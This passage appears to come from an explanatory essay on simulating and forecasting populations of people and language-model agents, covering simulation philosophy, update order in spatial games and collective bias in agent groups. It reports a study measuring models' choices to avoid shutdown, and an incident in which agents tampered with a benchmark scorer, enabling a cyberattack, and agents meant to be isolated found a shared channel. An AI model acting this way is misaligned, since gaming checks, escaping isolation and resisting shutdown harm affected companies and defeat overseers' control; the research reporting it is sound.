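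The closest experiments gave agents other kinds of information rather than forecasts. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), agents saw how often earlier agents had recommended each item, much like the participants in Music Lab. In *PoliticalSim* (2026), simulated voters took part in two rounds of an election. In single-seat districts, nearly all the voters who switched candidates in the second round did so strategically, at least with two of the language models. This suggests that such agents might also react to a forecast, but it doesn't show how strongly.

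There is better evidence that descriptions of AI can affect models that train on them. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied what the training text contained about AI. In two sets of questions, they then asked each model to choose between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown. The added text described AI systems in situations like those in only the first set.

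| Training text | Misaligned choices, first set | Misaligned choices, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Text about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Text about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had a much larger effect than adding bad ones. After further training, the model given extra text about misaligned AI even chose fewer misaligned actions than the model given ordinary text. The experiment shows that expectations about AI can be partly self-fulfilling through training, but it doesn't show how agents that are already running would react to a forecast.

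### Simulating people who read the forecast

A perfect simulation of the first election without a published forecast would give 48 per cent, but publishing that figure would make it wrong. To find a figure that would remain correct after publication, the forecaster must include voters' reactions to the forecast in the simulation and try different forecasts until one matches the simulated result. If the forecast is a single vote share and the result changes continuously with it, halving the range of possible forecasts ten times narrows the answer to about 0.1 percentage points, provided the forecaster averages out any randomness.

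This works only if the simulated voters react as real ones would. Making the simulation larger or more detailed does not help if its rules describe how people behaved when there were no forecasts. Researchers would need to measure how people respond to different announcements, preferably by varying the announcements at random.

Even a perfect simulation cannot produce a correct public forecast if announcing any forecast makes it false. An agent that reads a yes-or-no forecast of its next action and then does the opposite will falsify either answer, much like the program D in Turing's proof. A forecaster who knows the agent's rule can easily predict the action, but only if the prediction is kept secret from the agent.

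It can be easier to forecast a range than a single figure. In the first election, the candidate's share is between 40 and 65 per cent whatever figure the forecaster announces, so a forecast of that range will be correct as long as voters do not react to it more strongly than they would to a single figure. With complacent supporters, the range is 45 to 55 per cent, even though any single figure the forecaster announced would be wrong. For the bar, the range is 0 to 100 per cent, which does not help anyone decide whether to go.

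## Simulation as evidence

Philosophers disagree about what people learn from a simulation, such as one of voters reacting to a forecast. Some think it only shows what its assumptions imply, while others think it has much in common with an experiment. Bedau's definition of weak emergence assumes the first view, because it treats simulation as a way of deriving an outcome.

### Inference or experiment

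Beisbart and Norton (2012), in *Why Monte Carlo Simulations Are Inferences and Not Experiments*, argue that a simulation is a very long argument whose premises are its assumptions. In their view, people can learn about the world only by observing it or by drawing conclusions from what they already know. Running a simulation of voters doesn't involve observing any voters, so anything it shows about them must follow from its assumptions.

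Beisbart and Norton argue that random numbers are not an exception, even though nobody knows in advance what they will be, because researchers don't use them to learn about whatever produced them. Any source with the right distribution will do, including a deterministic program. In one of their examples, 10,000 random numbers give an estimate of 0.7851 for π/4, whose true value is 0.7854. The computer calculates an average, and a separate mathematical argument shows that an average over so many numbers is very probably close to the true value.

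Agent-based models need the same two steps. If a jam forms in 300 of 1,000 runs, statistical theory shows that the probability of a jam in the model is very likely within 3 percentage points of 30 per cent. This result is evidence about real roads only if real drivers behave roughly as the model assumes.

Morgan (2005), in *Experiments versus models*, accepts that economists experiment on their models by changing assumptions and seeing what happens. But she considers laboratory experiments stronger evidence, because they involve real people making real decisions. A model can surprise the economist who built it, but an experiment can also "confound" economists by producing behaviour that their theories cannot explain. One of her examples is cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. A simulation of agents who always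 maximise their own earnings could not have revealed that people often cooperate.

In *A tale of two methods*, Winsberg (2009) compares two physicists who study jets of gas near black holes. One sends shock waves through a tank of fluid, and the other runs a computer simulation. Neither has access to an actual jet, so both need a reason to think that their results apply to one. According to Winsberg, the real difference between the two methods is the kind of reason each physicist can give. The experimenter can often argue that the fluid and the jet are the same kind of thing, while the simulator has to argue that people know how to build good models of jets.

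The philosopher Wendy Parker sees less of a difference between simulations and experiments. As Winsberg explains, she defines an experiment as intervening on a system and observing how it changes, so someone who sets up a computer and watches what it does is experimenting on the computer. She also denies that experiments are always better evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives her example of the solar system, where a good simulation predicts the planets' orbits better than any experiment could.

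In *Are computer simulations experiments?*, Beisbart (2018) objects to classing simulations as experiments because experimenters intervene on and observe the system they want to learn about. Cosmologists who simulate galaxies want to learn about galaxies, not their computer, and they cannot intervene on galaxies. Beisbart suggests that simulations often model possible experiments, which would explain why simulations and experiments seem so similar. *Why computer simulations are not inferences* instead calls simulations "surrogate experiments", because they follow the logic of an argument but do not produce knowledge in the way arguments do.

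The inference view seems right about what justifies a result from an agent-based model. Parker's example of the solar system does not count against it. That simulation is reliable because astronomers have already tested its assumptions thoroughly. Few assumptions about how people influence one another have been tested as thoroughly.

### Opacity

Nobody can follow an argument with billions of steps. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process "epistemically opaque" to a person who does not know every element of it that matters for justifying the result. The process is essentially opaque if human limits prevent the person from ever knowing them all. Humphreys thinks most simulations are essentially opaque to people, and that this raises new questions for a philosophy of science that has always focused on human knowledge.

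Beisbart and Norton answer that an argument can be sound even if no human can grasp it. They point to Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, in which a computer solved about 100,000 separate problems. Twelve referees worked on the proof for four years but could not confirm all of it, which a proof-checking program has since done.

In *The Philosophy of Simulation*, Frigg and Reiss argue that simulation raises "few if any new philosophical problems". They give the example of a pendulum with a hinge in its arm. The equation of motion has an exact solution if the hinge is locked, but only a computer can solve it if the hinge is free. The symbols stand for the same angles and speeds in both cases, so the model relates to the world in the same way. Humphreys replies that an exact solution would still make a difference, because it would remove the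 opacity.

The model of phantom traffic jams supports Humphreys on this point. Its stability condition shows that jams depend on how quickly drivers adjust and how strongly their preferred speed depends on distance. A simulation of the same 20 cars produces a jam without showing which assumptions caused it. To find out, researchers have to change the assumptions one at a time and rerun the simulation.

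### Checking the program and checking the model

Frigg and Reiss separate two questions about reliability, and engineers call the corresponding checks verification and validation. Verification means checking whether the program solves the model correctly. Modelers can run cases with known answers, such as the ring of five, or shorten the time step and see whether the result changes. Validation means checking whether the model represents the real system well enough for its purpose, usually by comparing its output with data.

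A good match with data does not settle either question, because errors can cancel out. Suppose the number of people using an app grows continuously at a rate of 0.5 a week, which amounts to 65 per cent a week because new users bring in others before the week is over. A program that updates once a week would give 50 per cent at that rate, but it would match the data if its author overestimated the rate as 0.65. If a new policy then halves the true rate, growth falls to 28 per cent, while halving the program's rate gives 32.5 per cent. Switching to daily steps would have exposed the problem, because the program's original figure would have jumped from 65 to 86 per cent.

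Frigg and Reiss concede that simulation poses a new difficulty for modelling. When a simulation fails to fit the data, the fault may lie in the model's assumptions, the calculation or both, whereas with an exact solution it must lie in the assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that modellers sometimes choose equations partly because they cancel out errors in the calculation, so in practice it is hard to check the assumptions and the calculation separately.

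### Two agents who copy each other

The rule "each agent copies its neighbour" does not specify when each agent acts. Suppose two agents start with different choices, A and B, and each copies the other's last choice. If they update together, they swap choices at every step and never agree. If they take turns, the first to move copies the other and they agree from then on, so the order determines which choice survives.

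There are many possibilities in between, such as each agent acting at a given step with probability α, independently of the other. The two agents then reach agreement at the first step when exactly one of them acts. The probability that exactly one acts at any given step is 2α(1 − α).

| Probability of acting at each step (α) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of steps until they agree | 2 | 5.6 | 50.5 | Never |

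Endless swapping therefore happens only if everyone updates at the same time. The same is true of the majority ring on which A and B alternate all the way around. If one person checks before the others, that person switches to the neighbours' app, and the three of them never change again. *Coordination and equilibrium selection in games* updates agents one at a time in random order to prevent this kind of oscillation.

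### Cooperation on a grid

In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May published a simulation of the prisoner's dilemma on a square grid. Two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns *b* from a cooperator, and all other payoffs are zero. Each player plays its eight neighbours and itself, then copies whoever scored highest among those nine, with all players updating at the same time. Cooperators and defectors both survived indefinitely in constantly changing patterns, and other researchers took this as evidence that living in a fixed territory favours cooperation.

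A year later, Huberman and Glance reran the model in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, with a single defector at the centre of a 99 × 99 grid. When all players updated at the same time, they reproduced Nowak and May's pattern, which was still full of cooperators after 217 generations. When players updated one at a time in random order, at the same average rate and with the same payoffs, everyone was defecting within about 100 generations.

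The scores explain much of the difference. Patterns like Nowak and May's need a *b* between 1.8 and 2, so take 1.9.

| Player | Score |
|---|---|
| Cooperator with no defecting neighbours | 9 |
| Cooperator beside the straight side of a block of defectors | 6 |
| Defector on the straight side of the block | 3 × 1.9 = 5.7 |
| Defector at a corner of the block | 5 × 1.9 = 9.5 |

Defectors at the corners of the block outscore every cooperator nearby, so the block grows there. Along a straight side, cooperators score 6 and defectors score 5.7. When everyone updates at the same time, a stretch of defectors along that side switches to cooperation, and the boundary moves back by one row.

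When players update one at a time, only one defector on the side switches. The defectors to its left and right then have four cooperating neighbours instead of three, and score 7.6. The best cooperator near the player that switched scores only 7, so that player goes back to defecting at its next turn. Cooperators can't win back a straight side this way, while defectors still advance at the corners.

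Nowak, Sebastian Bonhoeffer and May replied in 1994 that cooperation survives at other payoffs and under other updating schemes. For example, if *b* is lowered to 1.2, a lone defector scores 9.6, enough for a neighbour to copy it. If players update one at a time, the two defectors then have seven cooperating neighbours each and score 8.4. Nobody else joins them, because a cooperator surrounded by cooperators scores 9, and they do not switch back, because every cooperator next to them scores less than 8.4. The other 9,799 players cooperate forever. Cooperation also survives if everyone updates together, but the number of defectors then alternates between one and nine, because all eight neighbours copy the lone defector at once, do badly and switch back.

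### What later comparisons found

Researchers have since compared updating schemes in many other games. *Evolutionary game theory* (2009) reviews this work and reports that several studies found Nowak and May's conclusions robust, or found that update order mattered only in particular versions of the game. In the snowdrift game, where the best reply to a defector is to cooperate, updating players one at a time can help or hurt cooperation. In *Evolution of Cooperation in Spatial Traveler's Dilemma Game*, the two schemes gave very similar results.

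Update timing had a large effect in *Distinguishing the opponents in the prisoner dilemma in well-mixed populations* (2010), which studied a population without spatial structure where players could treat each opponent differently. When half of all choices were cooperative at the start, cooperation always came to dominate if everyone updated together. When players updated one at a time, it never spread beyond the pairs who were already cooperating with each other, because two defectors can become two cooperators only if both switch at the same moment.

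Update order can reverse an effect. In *Boosting cooperation by involving extortion in spatial Prisoner's dilemma* (2014), players change strategy when they earn less than they aspire to. Moderate aspirations promoted cooperation when all players updated at once and inhibited it when they did not. In *Spatial patterns and scale freedom in a Prisoner's Dilemma cellular automata*, power laws that appeared under synchronous updating disappeared when players updated one at a time. A power law in a simulation is therefore weak evidence for a universality class until someone has tested it under another update order.

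### What to test

Huberman and Glance argue that most social systems have no global clock, so simulations of them should update one agent at a time. This is a good reason to distrust results that need perfect synchrony, but their method also assumes that all agents see the current state of their neighbours. When they let players react to out-of-date scores instead, cooperation returned, and longer delays produced more of it. Some systems do have a clock. Huberman and Glance mention seasonal breeding, and in the routing experiment with GPT-4o agents, all 18 agents chose a route in every round.

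If an outcome depends on the order in which agents update, it can be attributed only to the model until someone knows when the real agents act. The modeller must also specify the timing before anyone can verify the program, because a program that updates all agents together may correctly solve a model of yearly generations but poorly approximate a model in continuous time. *A guided tour of asynchronous cellular automata* (2014) notes that authors often use asynchronous updating without mentioning it.

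Several tests are cheap compared with building the model:

- Run the same rule from the same starts with everyone updating together, with one agent at a time, and with several values of α in between. Count time in updates per agent, so that a slower scheme does not look like a different outcome. The intermediate values matter because the change may be abrupt. *Prisoner's Dilemma with Semi-synchronous Updates* (2009) reports evidence of a sudden transition in a game between the two extremes.
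- Vary how old the agents' information is.
- Repeat the comparison at other payoffs, since the result at *b* = 1.9 does not hold at 1.2.
- If the outcome still depends on timing, look for records of when the real agents act, and use those times in the model.

Without such records, a forecaster can give the range of outcomes across all plausible schemes. At *b* = 1.9, starting from one defector, outcomes range from lasting cooperation to no cooperation. At *b* = 1.2, the schemes in which everyone updates together or one at a time leave between one and nine defectors among 9,801 players, which is precise enough for most purposes.

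## Whether explaining a pattern requires growing it

Joshua Epstein thinks social scientists need simulations like Nowak and May's for more than evidence. In his view, explaining a social pattern requires "growing" it, which means producing it in a model where individual agents follow plausible rules. His motto in *Agent-Based Computational Models And Generative Social Science* (1999) was "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence." He applied it only to how patterns form, and granted that an equilibrium proof may explain why a pattern lasts. In *Remarks on the Foundations of Agent-Based Generative Social Science* (2005), he dropped that limit and changed the motto's ending to "you didn't explain it".

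### The argument

Epstein's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Social patterns come from people who differ from one another, have limited information and interact mostly with those near them.
2. To explain a pattern is to show how such people could have arrived at it in a realistic time.
3. Proving that the pattern would last once people were in it does not show this.
4. An agent-based model that starts without the pattern and ends with it does.
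5. So if nobody has grown a pattern, nobody has explained it.

Epstein rejects the converse, that growing a pattern is enough to explain it. A model might put households in the right places by having them stumble around backwards and blindfolded, and nobody would accept that as an explanation. Rules that grow the pattern are only a candidate explanation, and researchers then have to find out whether people follow them, perhaps in a psychology laboratory.

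Epstein argues that every simulation run is "a strict deduction", in reply to critics who say that simulation lacks the rigour of mathematics. The starting state and the rules are the premises, and the program applies the rules until it reaches the pattern. This holds even when the simulation uses random numbers, because the computer calculates them from a starting number, and the same starting number produces the same run.

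He is right, and Beisbart and Norton hold much the same view. But a single run shows only that the pattern follows from the rules together with one sequence of random numbers. If the pattern appears in one run out of a thousand, that run is still a valid deduction, but the rules do not explain why the pattern is common in real societies.

The weakest step is the last one. Even if growing a pattern is a good way to explain it, there may be others.

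### Explanations without a run

Epstein has good reasons for distrusting equilibrium proofs. Economists can prove that a large class of economies has an odd number of equilibria, but the proof doesn't show how to find one, let alone how a population would reach it. Even when an equilibrium is easy to find, people may never reach it. In *Inverse Generative Social Science*, Epstein (2023) describes an experiment in which two RAND researchers played the prisoner's dilemma 100 times in a row. Perfectly rational players would have defected every time, but one cooperated in 68 games and the other in 78.

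Other arguments that use no simulation do show how a pattern forms. For example, the stability condition for phantom traffic jams follows from the drivers' rule and covers every ring of cars, while a simulation covers only one. Epstein could reply that this algebra is itself a way of growing the pattern, since he wrote in 1999 that growing does not necessarily involve computers. But then the motto does not require simulation. If the algebra does not count as growing, the motto is false for the breakdown of evenly flowing traffic.

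Epstein also thinks that standard epidemic equations do not explain an epidemic, even when they give the same curve as an agent-based model, because they leave out the individuals. During the COVID-19 pandemic, such equations helped epidemiologists estimate how many people needed to be vaccinated, but did not show how to persuade them. His objection is fair for equations fitted to totals, but less fair for a mean-field equation derived from a micro rule. In the earlier app example, the equation shows how a change in the rule for installing the app would move the tipping point.

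*ABM fundamentalism*, a blog post about Epstein's motto, gives a different kind of counterexample. The sociologist Charles Perrow explained major industrial accidents by the way organisations work. Researchers in this tradition trace an accident back to its causes and compare it with other cases, and they find that poor supervision and communication matter more than factors such as operator error. This looks like a good explanation, even though the researchers don't grow an accident in a model.

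Epstein would probably answer that a link between poor supervision and accidents is itself something to explain. He says the same of statistical relations between totals, which he calls targets for agent-based models to grow. That may be a good research programme, but it makes the motto true by definition. In 2023 he called one version of the point, that a model does not explain what it assumes without generating, "purely definitional". Someone who uses "explain" more broadly has no reason to accept his conclusion.

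A related blog post, *Generativism*, objects that much social life is centrally organised, as in an army or a choir, and that agent-based models seem unable to represent this. This objection is weaker, because a modeller can include a commander as one of the agents, and Epstein accepts models that assume an institution such as the US Federal Reserve.

### Many rules for one pattern

Different rules can grow the same pattern, especially when the target is loosely defined. In one of Epstein's illustrations, three people hold six units of wealth, split 3:2:1. It does not matter who is richest, so a model succeeds if it produces any of six arrangements. Suppose each unit goes to one of the three people at random. Of the 3⁶ = 729 equally likely outcomes, 360 give a 3:2:1 split, so a rule with no economics in it grows the target about half the time.

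Real patterns are usually harder to reproduce, but a model that matches one can still leave open which rule people follow. Even a perfect match to a critical exponent provides little evidence about the rule, because every system in the same universality class shares that exponent.

The Artificial Anasazi model had a much more detailed target. Archaeologists knew roughly how many Anasazi households lived in Arizona's Long House Valley between 800 and 1300 AD, and where. They also had a reconstruction of the valley's water, droughts and potential maize harvest for every hectare and year. Epstein and his colleagues placed simulated households where the real ones had been in 800, gave them rules for choosing homes and fields, and compared the simulated history with the archaeological one.

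According to Epstein's 1999 account, the simulated population rose and fell at the right times and crashed around 1300, and households clustered in some of the right places. But the model generally put too many people in the valley, and some stayed after 1300, when the real inhabitants all left. Epstein suggests that the valley could still have supported people, so social or institutional causes probably contributed to their departure.

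The inference from the model's failure is interesting but shaky, because a model that overestimates the population for much of five centuries may also overestimate how many people the land could feed at the end. The match in timing is also weak evidence for the particular rules. The researchers supplied the yearly maize potential, and any population that simply followed the harvest would probably have risen and fallen at similar times. To find out how much the rules contributed, they would have to compare the model with that simpler alternative.

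*Generativism* goes further and argues that abstract models never show what generated a real event, because they leave out most of its causes. But that argument would also rule out good explanations. Newton's laws explain why heavy and light objects fall together, even though the explanation ignores air resistance. Leaving out causes undermines an explanation only if those causes would change the result. They may well have done so in Long House Valley, since the model could not produce the final departure.

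### Searching for the rules

Epstein responds to the problem of rival rules by looking for more of them. In inverse generative social science, researchers start from the pattern and have a computer search for rules that produce it. They must specify the target pattern, the ingredients of possible rules, the permitted ways of combining them, a measure of fit, a search method and a stopping point. The search usually imitates evolution by discarding rules that fit badly, then mutating the others and exchanging parts between them.

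One search was for rules that would reproduce decades of data on drinking in New York State. The rules could combine the pleasure people get from drinking, how much they think others drink, how much they think others disapprove, and their own autonomy. The best-fitting rule had square roots nested three deep. Of the top eight rules, the simplest used only pleasure and fitted worst. In a second search, for rules that would keep neighbourhoods racially mixed, the top-ranked rule was simple, combining only the share of a household's neighbours who were of its own race and how often it had moved before. Gunaratne and Garibay applied the same approach to the Artificial Anasazi model in 2020.

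Epstein acknowledges that such a search is not guaranteed to find every rule that fits, or even the best one. The search also makes it harder at first to choose between rules, because it adds candidates without testing any of them on people. Hardly anyone calculates nested square roots when deciding whether to order a drink, though the formula may approximate something that people do.

A set of rival rules is useful to a forecaster even if nobody can choose between them. Hurricane forecasters combine several models into a cone of possible paths, and Epstein suggests treating rival rules the same way. If every rule that fits the past predicts that a tax will reduce drinking, it matters less which rule is correct.

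### Must a good explanation predict?

Epstein treats explanation and prediction as separate goals, and thinks either is possible without the other. Thompson and Derr disagree in *Contra Epstein, Good Explanations Predict*. They say his view that predictive success should play only a minor role in judging explanations contradicts centuries of scientific practice. They suspect he wants to protect agent-based models from the complaint that they don't forecast events, and they think the models need no such protection.

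Both sides have a point, because "prediction" can mean different things. The stability condition for traffic cannot predict when or where a jam will form, and that is no reason to reject it, but an experiment like the one by Tadaki and colleagues could still show that its critical density is wrong. If an explanation predicts nothing, nobody can tell it apart from its rivals. Epstein especially needs such predictions, since he concedes that several rules may grow the same pattern.

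Prediction alone is not enough to explain a pattern. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) points out that a barometer predicts the weather without causing it. To know what would happen if we changed something, we need to know the causes.

### When the rule is a language model

Many recent simulations use language models as agents. Researchers describe a person and what that person sees, then ask the model what the person does next. Part of Epstein's argument still applies to these simulations, because a language model is a computer program, and each run is a deduction when its weights and random numbers are fixed. But nobody can interpret the premises of that deduction, which include billions of numerical weights.

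This matters because Epstein wants rules that someone could write out in English. A prompt is in English, but it is only part of the micro rule, since the weights determine how the model responds to it. Humphreys's point about opacity therefore applies to each agent's decision as well as to the run as a whole. Epstein compares a language model's imitation of people to a perfect recording of a soprano, which reveals nothing about how vocal cords work.

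The model may also already contain the pattern that researchers hope to grow. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, warn that language models may reproduce historical events from their training text. For instance, the training text of a language model simulating an Anasazi household may say that everyone left around 1300. If the simulated household then left around that date, this would not show that drought or conflict was the cause.

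Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies that used interacting language models to simulate human behaviour. In 22 of them, the main check was subjective, such as whether the authors, paid raters or another language model found the behaviour believable, and 15 of those had no other check. Most studies relied on a single run, even though the models' answers vary by chance. Where researchers compared their agents with people, the differences could be large. One study reproduced the tendency of Reddit users to follow the first vote on a comment, but the effect was stronger among the agents than among humans.

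The review dates from early 2025, so it is weak evidence of how carefully researchers work now, but its main criticism does not depend on the date. Many researchers test social media simulations by checking whether the posts read like real ones, even though a post's spread depends on who reacts to whom and when. Zhao and colleagues similarly argue that tests of whether an agent remembers facts or stays in character can show that the agent works, but not that a simulated society behaves like a real one for the same reasons.

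Zhao and colleagues propose a four-level scale to separate these claims. The table uses their example, a simulation of opinions on social media.

| Level | What the researchers have | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A working simulation | Agents post, reply and share freely |
| 1 | A defined pattern that it reproduces | The agents' opinions become polarised |
| 2 | A hypothesis about which parts stand for which real causes | The feed promotes popular posts, which drives users apart |
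| 3 | Evidence for the hypothesis | Surveys set the starting opinions, and promoting popular posts less reduces polarisation |

By Epstein's standard, a level 1 model has grown the pattern, but Zhao and colleagues say it explains nothing yet. The scale is a useful checklist, but it does not measure how strong an explanation is. Any relevant evidence is enough for level 3, and Zhao and colleagues let each field decide how much evidence is convincing.

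### Restoring the mechanism

One way to find out what causes a pattern among language models is to add a single rule and see what changes. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, did this by adding one sentence to every agent's description and comparing each run with a matching run without it. In one of their four simulated worlds, 32 households decided whether to leave a racially mixed block. Without an added sentence, 5.8 per cent of white households and 3.4 per cent of Black households left in each half-year, a gap of 2.4 percentage points. The gap widened to 6.0 points when each family was described as preferring not to live where most neighbours were of another kind, and narrowed to 0.7 points when each was described as wanting its children to grow up among different kinds of people.

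Across the four worlds, 12 of 23 rules clearly had the predicted effect. In a game where players could contribute to a shared fund, Liu and colleagues tried 26 wordings of a rule about disliking unequal outcomes. Half of them moved contributions in the opposite direction to the prediction, whereas every wording of a rule about maximising one's own money reduced contributions.

A rule can also produce the predicted effect for a reason other than the one the theory gives. In another simulated world, Liu and colleagues told agents, "You tend to do what the people around you were doing." The average contribution rose by 1.76 credits, as the theory of contagious cooperation predicts. But the agents gave more even in the first round (7.3 credits compared with 5.7), before they had seen what anyone else did, so copying cannot explain that increase. A researcher who looked only at the final average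 would have concluded that the simulation supported contagion.

Another approach is to change the model's internal activity directly. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) offered Llama 3.3 a choice between 50 tokens for certain and an even chance of a larger prize or nothing. Someone indifferent to risk would switch to the gamble once the prize exceeded 100 tokens, but the model switched at about 125. Telling it to be "barely risky" had no effect, but telling it to be "slightly risky" made it gamble for prizes of only 20 to 25 tokens.

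Fan and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal activity whether it would take the gamble, which gave them a direction in that activity that corresponds to risk-taking. By adding more or less of it, they could set the switching point anywhere from about 30 to 200 tokens, with an average error of about 2. The switching point is therefore something like the adjustable threshold in Schelling's segregation model, and researchers could vary it to see how a whole population responds.

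Fan and colleagues have not yet tried steering with interacting agents, and it works better for some traits than others. When the model had to list uses for a brick, asking it to reason step by step made its answers more creative, but amplifying internal features associated with creativity did not. Successful steering also shows only that changing the model's internal activity changes its choices. The model may normally make those choices in some other way, and people may make theirs in yet another.

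### Stand-ins for people and agents in their own right

Whether researchers need to compare language models with people depends on what the models represent. If a simulated voter stands in for a human voter, researchers need evidence that real voters would act the same way. If researchers want to know how a population of AI agents behaves, they are studying the models themselves. When Goodyear and colleagues had 18 GPT-4o agents choose routes, the results were direct evidence about GPT-4o agents, whether or not people would choose the same routes. The studies in Larooij and Törnberg's review all aimed to represent human behaviour, so the review's figures do not count against research on AI agents.

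Researchers who study AI agents still have to show that their experiment resembles the real system. A company's agents may have different instructions, tools and information from those in the laboratory. Zhao and colleagues note that companies sometimes change their models or add hidden instructions without telling users, so the same experiment may give a different result a month later.

Opacity makes such a population harder to explain more than it makes it harder to predict. Forecasters can measure an agent's response function, the probability that it acts in a certain way given what it sees the others do. They can put these probabilities into a mean-field equation or a simulation without knowing how the weights produce them. The result may explain the collective pattern, but not why the agents respond as they do. Similarly, the theory of traffic jams explains stop-and-go waves without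 explaining why drivers take time to react.

That gap becomes a problem for prediction when conditions change. A response function measured under one set of instructions may not hold under another, and the 26 wordings of the rule about inequality show how much a small change can matter. A forecaster who understood why the agents responded as they did might know in advance which changes would leave the function intact. Without that understanding, the forecaster has to measure the responses again.

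## Forecasting populations of language-model agents

A population of AI agents can cause harm even if each agent behaves well when tested alone. The agents may settle on a convention that favours one group of people (collective bias), pass a harmful post from one to the next (a cascade), or give up correct answers because their neighbours disagree (herding). Researchers can ask a language model the same question as many times as they like, so they can measure how one agent responds to others and calculate from this what a whole population would do.

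### Two real populations

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) reports that these agents worked together to tamper with the program that scored them on a benchmark, which led to a successful cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Indirect tipping* mentions what may be the same incident, in which agents that were supposed to run in isolation found a shared channel and developed conventions for using it within hours.

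A larger population posts on Moltbook, a social media site for AI agents. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) analyses over 4 million posts from about 185,000 active agents and finds many of the statistical regularities seen on human social media. People are also present on the site, so it is unclear how much of this activity comes from agents.

*Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) identified 10,323 cascades on Moltbook, nearly all of them spreading text or memes. In one of its statistical models, the probability that an agent adopts something rises from about 1 per cent after one exposure to 9 per cent after ten. In another, each further exposure is associated with a 47 per cent lower rate of adoption. Differences between agents could explain both results. Very active agents may see and copy more, while agents that have seen something many times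 without copying it may be the least interested. It is hard to separate these differences from the effect of exposure by observing the site alone.

### From one agent to a population

An experiment can separate them, because researchers control what the agent sees. The method has three steps:

1. Describe a situation to the model, including what other agents have done, and find the probability of each possible action.
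2. Repeat this for every situation an agent might face. The resulting table is the agent's response function.
3. Run a simulation that draws actions from the table instead of calling the model, or put the table into a mean-field equation.

Suppose agents talk in random pairs, once per round, and each says A or B. An agent with no history is equally likely to say A or B. An agent that last heard A always says A, but one that last heard B says B only 90 per cent of the time. In a large population, half the agents say B in the first round, 45 per cent in the second, 40.5 per cent in the third and about 5 per cent after 20 more rounds. The population ends up agreeing on A, although a single agent tested without a history would show no preference.

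*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a naming game of this kind. Two agents at a time choose between two words, and each gains 100 points if they match or loses 50 if they don't. Agents remember up to five of their most recent conversations, each with four possible outcomes, so there are 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible memories. For each memory, Flint and colleagues read the probability of each word directly from the model's output.

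Researchers tested four models on eleven pairs of words that are prone to stereotypes, such as "her" and "his". In groups of 24, interaction could strengthen an agent's initial preference, reverse it, or produce a strong collective preference where single agents had none. The four models started with almost the same preference between "her" and "his", but groups of Qwen and Phi agents converged on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents converged on "his".

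Larger groups were more predictable. In small groups, a word that got ahead by luck could win. Above a certain size, the same word won every time, provided the group could reach consensus. That size was two agents for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White". Testing a small group can therefore give the wrong answer for a large one. A single Llama agent tends to choose "straight" over "gay", for example, and only groups of six or more reverse this.

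For large populations, Flint and colleagues derived a mean-field equation. Let *x*ₖ be the share of agents with memory *k*, and let *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) be the probability that an agent with memory *i* ends up with memory *k* after talking to one with memory *j*. Then

d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢⱼ *x*ᵢ *x*ⱼ *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*).

An agent loses its current memory when it has another conversation, and the sum covers all the ways an agent can arrive at memory *k*. There are at most 1,365 equations for any number of agents, so this is a shortcut. It predicts which word will win and shows that large Llama populations never agreed on "old" or "young" because neither consensus was properly stable.

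Flint and colleagues describe some of these biases as absent in individual agents, but this is true only of an agent's first choice. The preference is already present in how the agent responds to different histories, and anyone with the full table of those responses can calculate the result. The experiment shows that testing an agent's first answer is not enough to rule out a bias. It doesn't show that the agents would treat people unfairly, because the words do not refer to anybody.

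### Who talks to whom

Passaro and colleagues ran the same response tables on networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. In 42 combinations of model and word pair, every run reached consensus, and in 40 of these the same word won most runs on every network. The two exceptions both involved GPT-4o. In one, "she" beat "he" in at least 95 per cent of runs when all agents could talk to one another, but when each agent had only four fixed contacts, "he" won 71 per cent of runs with 1,000 agents and every run with 100,000. A forecast that ignored the network structure would have missed this reversal, and it would have been wrong more often with more agents.

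Networks also affect how easily a few agents can overturn a convention. On the most unequal network, agents that always promoted the other word typically had to make up 16 per cent of the population if they were placed at random, but only 3 per cent if they had the most contacts. Well-connected agents therefore deserve the closest monitoring. *Indirect tipping* adds that the required share can vary greatly between pairs of conventions, so a population that resists one change may be vulnerable to another.

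### Predicting cascades

In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Fabian Baumann and Michele Starnini studied how political posts spread among 1,000 agents running on Mistral 7B, a small open model. They told the model that *m* of the *k* accounts it followed supported a post, and asked whether it would share the post. They did this 200 times for each combination of *m* and *k* they measured, and called the fraction of yes answers *f*(*m*, *k*).

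An agent that declines gets another chance each time one more contact shares the post. The probability that it has shared by the time *m* contacts have done so is therefore

*F*(*m*, *k*) = 1 − [1 − *f*(1, *k*)] × [1 − *f*(2, *k*)] × … × [1 − *f*(*m*, *k*)].

For instance, if the agent's probabilities of sharing at the first three exposures are 5, 10 and 20 per cent, the probability that it has shared by the third is 1 − 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 32 per cent.

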